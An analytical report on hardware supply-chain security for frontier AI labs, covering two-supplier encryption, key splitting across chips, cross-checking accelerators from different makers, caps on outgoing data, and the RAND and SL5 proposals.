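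## Using two suppliers so that neither has to be trusted

A lab that has opened every server and checked every spare part still can't rule out a Trojan inside a chip. For some jobs it doesn't need to, because it can combine devices from unrelated suppliers so that an attacker gains nothing by compromising only one of them. This works well for encrypting traffic and storing keys, but less well for AI accelerators, because each one needs the model's actual weights to do its job.

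### Two layers of encryption

The NSA, which has altered other countries' network equipment in transit, protects some American secrets by using two suppliers so that it doesn't have to trust either. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified program lets government agencies send classified data over untrusted networks using commercial products. NSA policy makes the program the first option to consider.

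The rules for linking two sites, summarized in NSA's *Capability Packages*, call for "two nested, independent encryption tunnels". At the sending site, an inner device encrypts the data, and an outer device encrypts the result with different keys. The receiving site removes the layers in reverse order.

A malicious outer device receives only data that the inner device has already encrypted. A malicious inner device can read everything, but whatever it sends passes through the outer device, which encrypts it again. An eavesdropper on the network therefore needs both sets of keys. The inner device might still leak a little data by varying the size and timing of its packets, and either device can cut the link.

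In December 2015 the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its NetScreen firewalls, which a skilled attacker could use to decrypt traffic. A customer with a second layer of encryption from another company would have lost only one of the two layers.

Customers choose both devices from an approved list. According to the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, a laboratory evaluates each product, and the manufacturer agrees to fix flaws promptly. The NSA also considers the manufacturer's supply chain and any foreign ownership. Two products from different manufacturers count as independent. One manufacturer can supply both layers only if it documents how the products differ in encryption hardware, operating system, software libraries and development teams. It must also explain how it keeps supply-chain risk no higher than it would be with two manufacturers.

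According to NSA's *Components List*, Cisco had such an approval in December 2020 for links between sites. The approvals on the current list, for Samsung, Curtiss-Wright and KLC, all cover encrypting stored data.

The published rule requires no such comparison when the two products come from different companies. This is a weakness, because different companies may buy the same processor, license the same encryption circuit, or use the same fab or free software. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, affected products from both Cisco and Juniper. A lab would do better to ask the NSA's single-manufacturer questions about every pair of products, and also ask who made the chips.

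It also has few brands to choose from. The current list has 23 entries for VPN gateways, one of the two types of device that can create the tunnels. Fifteen are Cisco products, and the rest come from six other companies.

Both layers can also fail together if they rely on the same mathematics. In March 2026 the NSA added post-quantum algorithms to its rules for managing the keys of both tunnels, but as goals rather than requirements. Outsiders can't tell how much the agency thinks two layers reduce the risk, because its risk assessments are classified.

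### Splitting a key among several chips

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to the chips that store cryptographic keys. In the paper's device, Myst, no chip ever holds a whole key. Each chip picks a random number as its share, and the key is the sum of the shares, which no chip ever calculates.

Suppose three chips generate the shares 5, 9 and 3, and the key is their sum, in arithmetic that wraps around at 23. The key is then 17. A thief who steals the 5 and the 9 can't work out the key, because the third share could be any of 23 values. Real shares are 256-bit numbers.

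An encrypted message has two parts, C₁ and C₂, which are points on an elliptic curve. Subtracting 17 × C₁ from C₂ gives the message. Each chip multiplies C₁ by its own share, and the computer that requested the decryption subtracts all three results:

C₂ − 5C₁ − 9C₁ − 3C₁ = C₂ − 17C₁

The computer gets the message but not the key, because with numbers of realistic size nobody can work back from 5C₁ to 5.

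When the chips create the key, each publishes a public version of its share, and these values add up to the public key. A malicious chip that received the others' values first could choose its own to cancel them out, leaving a public key whose private key it already holds. Myst therefore requires every chip to send a hash of its public value before any chip reveals one. The chips then check each value against its hash.

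The prototype has 120 smart-card chips, similar to those in bank cards, in 40 groups of three. Each group combines chips from different manufacturers. A decryption took about 119 milliseconds with one chip and less than 1% longer with ten, because the chips work in parallel. Creating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one. All 40 groups together could do 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. At that decryption rate, Myst could unlock 10,000 servers in about 32 seconds, which is fast enough for an AI cluster.

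The number of chips needed for each operation determines which failures the group can survive:

| Arrangement | Malicious chips it can contain without leaking the key | Chips that can stop working |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0 | 0 |
| Three chips, all needed | 2 | 0 |
| Three chips, any two enough | 1 | 1 |

The prototype needs all three chips in a group to work, so one malicious chip can stop its group. Extra groups don't help, because each contains a chip from the same malicious manufacturer. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this because a chip that stops working is easier to find and replace than one that leaks information unnoticed.

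Myst protects the key even if every chip is malicious, as long as no single attacker controls all of them. A lab could combine a Chinese chip with an American and a European one. If each chip had a backdoor for its home government, all three governments would have to cooperate to get the key.

But the lab still has to trust the software, which is the same on every chip, and the person who sets up the device. An attacker who takes over a computer with permission to use Myst can also use it to decrypt or sign messages, but cannot extract the key.

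### Checking one maker's accelerator with another's

Running an AI model on shares of its weights is possible in principle, but it is far too slow for a frontier model. A lab can instead repeat a calculation on another maker's accelerator and compare the results. Aircraft engineers have long used a similar method. Mavroudis and colleagues cite the Boeing 777's flight computer, which repeats its calculations on three processors and takes a majority vote.

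Two accelerators from different makers won't give identical answers even if neither has been tampered with, because computers round as they calculate and the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, (10,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 10,000, because the machine rounds 10,004 down to 10,000 after each addition. But 10,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 10,010. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, and over a long training run the small differences can grow until the two models are clearly different. The lab should therefore save the model's state, repeat one training step from that state on the other machine, and allow a small difference between the results.

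An attacker can try to keep the damage within the allowed difference. Random rounding errors partly cancel out, but a steady push in one direction adds up. If the typical rounding error is 1 unit per step, the errors add up to about 100 units after 10,000 steps, while a bias of only 0.1 units per step adds up to 1,000. Averaging the differences over about 900 samples would reveal this bias, because the random part of the average would shrink to about 0.03. The lab would first have to measure any consistent difference between clean machines, and would need to know which of the model's many numbers to check.

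Repeating everything would roughly double the computing bill. Repeating 1% of the work at a site with 40,000 GPUs would take the equivalent of 400 more GPUs, or about $16 million at $40,000 each. Engineers would have to make the training software run on both makers' chips and keep the two versions consistent. The comparison would also catch faulty chips that miscalculate without reporting an error.

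The odds follow the same formula as inspecting a random sample of chips destructively under a microscope. If the lab repeats a random 1% of the steps, it has a 95% chance of catching a Trojan that corrupts 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one that corrupts a single step. One bad step usually does little harm in training, but one bad answer can do much more once the model is in use, for example if the model is reviewing changes to the lab's own security software.

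An attacker could design the Trojan to activate only when a secret phrase appears in the input. Test questions would almost certainly not contain the phrase, so the lab should sample real work instead. It should also repeat every calculation where one mistake would be serious.

The lab has to choose the samples after the first machine has delivered its results. Otherwise, a Trojan could stay inactive during the steps that will be checked. The lab also has to compare the results that the rest of the cluster actually used. If two machines disagree, a third can help show which one is wrong.

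### Limiting what a bad chip can send out

Repeating the work on a second maker's chips doesn't prevent theft of the model weights, and could make it easier. Both sets of accelerators hold the weights, so a Trojan in either could leak them. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each maker, the chance of compromising at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. With two nested encryptors from different makers and the same odds, the attacker must compromise both, and the chance is 1%.

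A better defense against theft is a gate that limits how much data can leave the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the limit in hardware, which would work even if nobody noticed the attempted theft, but they don't specify what the limit should be.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. The table shows how long a thief who used all of the allowed capacity would need to steal them under two possible limits.

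| Limit | Average speed | Full copy (2,000 GB) | Compressed copy (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the weights' size a year (100 GB) | 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 5 years |
| 50 GB a month | 152 kilobits a second | 40 months | 10 months |

The compressed copy stores each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually makes a model somewhat worse but still useful. The stricter limit is much safer, because under the looser one a thief could finish stealing this copy in ten months, perhaps before the lab had replaced the model.

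A research site could probably work within the stricter limit, which at six bytes a word allows about 500 words a second, or 45 million a day. A public chatbot would exceed it. If 100 million people each received 1,000 words a day, the service would send out 600 gigabytes daily, which adds up to more than the size of the weights every four days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area.

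An attacker may not need to steal the weights. The stricter limit still lets out about 17 billion words a year, and an attacker could train an imitation on the model's answers. RAND also notes that a model's architecture, the structure its developers choose before training, is much smaller than its weights and harder to protect.

No practical limit on network traffic can stop a key from leaking, because keys are so small. A lab that limits its network has to move large files between sites on encrypted disks, and a thief who stole one of these disks could use a leaked key to decrypt it. The lab can reduce this risk by giving each disk its own key and re-encrypting the weights with a different key when they arrive. The accelerators then never hold the key to a disk that has been outside the building.

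The limit also depends on the device that enforces it, because a malicious gate could report 25 kilobits a second while sending far more. A transmitter whose circuits can't run faster than the limit is safer than software that counts bytes, and a separate meter on the outgoing cable can check the speed continuously. With two limiters in series from different suppliers, an attacker would have to compromise both, because the slower one sets the speed. But the limiters control only the cable they sit on, so a chip could still leak data through the management network or a hidden radio, and an employee could carry out a disk.

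### When both suppliers use the same fab

Using two suppliers helps most if no single attacker can reach both. Mavroudis and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of k chips keeps its key secret as

1 − pᵏ

where p is the chance that an attacker has compromised any one chip. If p is 10%, three chips give 99.9%. But the formula assumes that the compromises are independent. If there is also a 1% chance that an attacker controls a fab that made all the chips, the result can never exceed 99%, however many chips the lab adds.

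Accelerators have this problem because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Buying a second brand of accelerator protects a lab well against a corrupt engineer at Nvidia or a stolen Nvidia signing key, but less well against someone inside TSMC.

It still makes sabotage harder for an attacker at TSMC, who would have to alter two very different designs. Both Trojans would also have to produce nearly the same wrong answer for the same input, or the comparison would expose them. For theft, the attacker needs to alter only one design.

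A lab could run some of its checks on chips from a different fab. Intel makes many of its server processors in its own fabs, and these processors can do the same arithmetic as an accelerator, but much more slowly. Repeating 1% of a training run on them would probably cost too much, but they could check a smaller sample.

Memory is harder to diversify, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also make most ordinary server memory. The lab could at least try to check each machine using another whose memory comes from a different company. To do this, it would need the vendors to disclose which memory each machine contains.

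Small security devices offer the most choice of supplier. Several smart-card chipmakers, including Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Samsung, own fabs, according to Mavroudis and colleagues. But TSMC and the Chinese foundries SMIC and Hua Hong also make smart-card chips for other companies, so chips from different brands may come from the same fab. A lab building a key store should ask each supplier where the particular chip was made.

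## What the SL5 proposals ask of hardware, and what a lab can buy

A lab that asks its suppliers where they make their chips must also decide which answers to accept. Two documents offer a benchmark for protection against the strongest states. RAND's 2024 study lists measures for each of its five security levels, and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns the fifth level into clauses that a lab could put in its contracts. RAND's list includes measures that no one can buy today. The draft standard is more practical, but it includes no way to detect a backdoor added at the fab.

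| Subject | RAND, 2024 | SL5 draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | SL3: reputable companies that someone has reviewed. SL5: the lab itself, or providers that a highly reliable source recommends | Continuous assessment of all suppliers, and several sources for critical parts where feasible |
| Subcontractors | SL3: any supplier who could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the lab | The main contractor's security terms also bind subcontractors |
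| Design and firmware | SL4: source-code audit of all hardware. SL5: formal verification of key components | Security features that the lab requests before the chip's design is final |
| Inspection | SL5: close inspection of every device in the isolated network, for example weekly | Tests on a sample of accelerators, plus X-ray, material and electrical checks of critical hardware |
| Physical attack | SL5: a tamperproof module for the weights | Tamper protection for the accelerator's processor and memory, and shielded racks |

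### RAND's hardest requirements

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input. For a chip that limits outgoing traffic, an engineer might prove that no sequence of inputs can make it send more than 50 gigabytes in a month, the cap RAND sets for an isolated SL5 network. The proof covers only what the specification mentions. If nobody wrote a rule about the chip's debugging port, an attacker might still get data out through it. The lab would also have to check that the fab built the verified design. RAND asks for such proofs only for components critical to the security of the weights. They are realistic for a small traffic-limiting chip, but much less so for a GPU.

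The supplier rule is harder to satisfy. RAND gives the national security community as an example of a reliable source that could provide labs with a short list of trusted suppliers. No public list of this kind exists for AI servers or accelerators. The closest equivalents are the Pentagon's list of accredited chip suppliers and the NSA's list of encryption products, but neither covers GPUs.

For models in use, RAND suggests a sealed module that can run and fine-tune a model but can't output its weights. It would work like the devices that protect the most sensitive encryption keys, but on a vastly larger scale. RAND knew of no existing version. RAND also says the enclosure should meet level 6 of a US government standard. This is presumably a mistake, because the standard has only four levels, so a lab couldn't copy that clause into a contract.

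Weekly inspection is possible but expensive. RAND wants inspectors to look for drill holes, replaced cables and unauthorized devices. Opening and checking 10,000 servers takes about 15,000 person-hours, so doing it every week would require about 375 full-time staff. At $100 an hour, they would cost $78 million a year, or about 5% of the price of the site's GPUs. Checking only the outside of each server would be much cheaper, but inspectors would miss much of what they could find by opening it.

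### What the draft adds

The draft builds on NIST's general catalog of security controls and adds instructions for AI labs. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Chip features are an example, because the designer has to include them before sending the layout to the fab. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If a new accelerator takes three years from first plans to volume production, the designer of a chip for 2029 needs the lab's requirements in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

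Before accepting a delivery, the lab would test a sample of accelerators. Its staff would try to read protected memory from the host, check an attestation, and try to load unsigned firmware, which the chip should reject. A few chips are probably enough, because a design mistake would affect every chip. But neither these tests nor the draft's X-ray and electrical checks would find a dormant Trojan inside a GPU.

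Shielded racks are the draft's most useful defense against a chip with a hidden radio, because they work even if nobody finds the chip. The draft requires 100 decibels of shielding for systems that process the most sensitive models, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through. A one-watt transmitter inside the rack would produce a tenth of a nanowatt outside. That is still about as strong as an ordinary Wi-Fi signal, so the draft also requires shielding around the room and bans wireless devices inside it. Shielding doesn't stop a chip from sending data through the network cable, so the draft also limits how much data can leave the cluster.

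The draft could deepen a lab's dependence on its vendor because it requires the accelerator to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and doesn't require a second signature from the lab. It also calls the identity key burned into each chip "unforgeable", although someone at the factory might be able to copy it.

### Where the draft stops

Backdoors added during manufacture can bypass every other safeguard, but Thiergart and colleagues address them in only one sentence, telling chip companies to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and integration. Their draft doesn't specify which technology, who should check it, or what evidence the lab should receive.

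Ten of the 14 clauses in the draft's chapters on acquisition and supply chains refer the reader to NIST's general guidance on supply-chain risk. The clauses cover sensible steps, such as keeping an inventory of suppliers and screening a developer's staff, but a company could follow them all and still receive a GPU with a hardware Trojan. The draft's list of open questions about supply chains should include hardware Trojans, but it covers only screening data for malicious content.

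This is only a first version, and the Task Force can't require a test that nobody has invented. But a later version could require evidence that chip companies can already provide, such as wafer records and a reduced layout file for an independent laboratory. It could also ban standard cells that look alike under a microscope.

The SL5 draft suggests the Trusted Foundry program for some components, but notes that private companies can use it only when contracting for the government. A lab can still order chips as an ordinary customer from some of the same fabs, including GlobalFoundries' plant in New York, and get the same manufacturing process without the government's security service. The strongest encryptors, which the NSA certifies, are also limited to the government and its contractors.

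Government contracts are an uncertain way for a lab to gain access to protected suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was about to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work. A lab that relied on such work for its access could lose both. Even if the contract lasted, it might cover only chips for the government's systems, not those for the lab's own training cluster.

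### Nevo's proposal for a government program

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI hardware and software, which a single lab can't do. The map would track components from the factory to the data center and show which parts have only one source, which come from hostile countries or are vulnerable to them, and what the alternatives would cost. It would also include shipping routes and the places where someone could open a crate.

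This would be useful because most buyers don't know who made many of the chips in their racks. The Commerce Department could ask hundreds of companies for information they wouldn't give a customer. A complete map would also be very valuable to an attacker, so the department would have to protect it well.

The government could then draw up lists of trusted suppliers with strict security standards, which might satisfy RAND's SL5 rule. Nevo also suggests sharing anti-tamper technology that agencies have so far kept to themselves, and perhaps building a strategic reserve of critical components. A reserve makes more sense for power equipment than for accelerators, which lose value so quickly that storing 40,000 GPUs would waste about $400 million a year.

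### Current US law and guidance

The most relevant US law is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense act. It orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to require its contractors to follow that framework. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, theft and supply-chain risks, and its strictest rules must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers.

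Section 1513 names only one hardware risk, counterfeit parts. A GPU altered by the genuine fab isn't counterfeit, although the Pentagon could address it under the broader heading of tampering. The law applies to an AI system and "all associated components" involved in its development and use, and it lists code, weights, methods, data and evaluation software as examples. The Pentagon's reading of those words will determine whether a contractor's accelerators also count. Congressional Research Service (2026) describes another provision, for an AI security policy, that also mentions counterfeit parts.

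The Pentagon must weigh any requirement against the downsides of slowing AI development. It had to send Congress a progress report by mid-June 2026, but the section sets no deadline for the framework. A lab without a Pentagon contract has no duties under the framework.

The law also directs the Pentagon to build on CMMC, its existing program for checking contractors' cybersecurity, which is now in doubt. In July 2026 the department dropped its plan to require certificates from outside assessors and kept self-assessment (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). Officials were still reading companies' comments in September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Self-assessment would be weak evidence of hardware integrity, because a contractor can't report a Trojan it has no means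 of finding.

A newer Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its security guidance would be voluntary, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

International guidance is no stricter. In March 2026 Australia updated its advice on AI supply chains together with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. Most of the advice concerns data, models and software. For hardware, it recommends signed firmware, verified startup and separate management networks. It also advises organizations to make sure equipment is free of malicious content, but doesn't explain how to do this for a chip.

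### What the AI companies say they do

The companies' public statements deal mostly with firmware, access and encryption. In May 2024 OpenAI called for accelerators that can prove their identity and weights that only authorized chips can decrypt. The security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 covered attacks by many criminal groups, but not by state programs aimed specifically at the company. Google says it vets its component vendors and works with them to audit their products. Microsoft has long required security reviews of hardware for its Azure cloud. In 2023 Amazon had NCC Group review the design of Nitro, the system that separates Amazon's staff from customers' data.

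None of these statements is a promise of SL5 hardware. In 2025, Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments for models with comparable risks. DeepMind has since revised its framework. OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

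Like Google and Amazon, Microsoft has its own accelerator, called Maia. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing a chip with Broadcom. Anthropic mainly uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

A company that designs its own chips has one fewer vendor to trust. It holds the layout file needed to inspect finished chips, and it can add the draft's security features without persuading anyone else. But it has to guard the design against its own employees and those of any partner, such as Broadcom. It usually still depends on the same fab, since TSMC also makes Microsoft's current accelerators and reportedly OpenAI's.

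A private design may even make a fab attack more attractive, because a Trojan in a chip that only one company uses would reach only the intended victim, and far fewer outsiders would ever examine the chip. A Trojan in an Nvidia GPU would reach thousands of customers, any of whom might find it.

### Would labs accept these requirements?

There are good reasons to doubt that labs will adopt the SL5 proposals. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, and some thought them unnecessary. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm if a state steals or corrupts its model, and that it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't. Some of the draft's requirements would also offend suppliers. For instance, the draft would have a lab assign sensitivity levels to a chip company's engineers, with background checks repeated every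 13 to 18 months. A lab that insisted on this while accelerators were scarce might lose its place in the queue for them.

The usual reply is that a lab only needs to keep the option of adopting SL5 open for now. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets a goal of letting labs activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may need the highest security levels to start planning supply-chain verification now, even if they finish it years later.

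The argument is strong for chip features. Suppose a security feature adds 1%, or $16 million, to the price of a site's GPUs, and a lab without it would later have to replace them all for $1.6 billion. The feature is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 1%. The lab would have to pay again with each new generation of chips, but no amount of money would let it add the feature to installed GPUs in six months.

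The reply is weaker for buildings and inspection staff. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes building small prototypes first. Prototypes, plans, contract terms and questions to suppliers cost much less. But plans alone don't protect a lab, and a Trojan already in its chips would still be there when it activated SL5.

| Measure | Status | Main limit |
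|---|---|---|
| Supplier inventory and contract terms for subcontractors | Available now | Relies on what suppliers disclose |
| GPU attestation, checked against the lab's own list of devices | Available now | Doesn't examine the circuits |
| Outside review of firmware for management controllers and switches | Available now from willing vendors | Covers one version at a time |
| Opening every server on arrival and X-raying its boards | Available now | Misses changes inside chips |
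| Two encryptors from different makers | Available now | Both may contain chips from the same fab |
| A hardware cap on outgoing data | Available now | Can't stop small secrets from leaking |
| A simple gate chip that the lab commissions, reviews and samples under a microscope | Available now, at a high price per chip | May miss a Trojan in only a few of the chips |
| The Trusted Foundry program for small chips | Available with government help | Can't supply a modern accelerator |
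| NSA-certified encryptors | Available with government help | Protect only the links between sites |
| A list of vetted hardware suppliers | Possible with government help | Nobody has published one for AI hardware |
| A source-code audit of all hardware in a current AI rack | Not available | Vendors keep most of the firmware secret |
| A commercial accelerator with all the features in the SL5 draft | Not available | Chip companies would need years to design it |
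| A sealed module that runs a frontier model without releasing its weights | Not available | Nobody has built one |
| Proof that a finished accelerator matches its design | Not available | Full inspection destroys the chip and takes too long |
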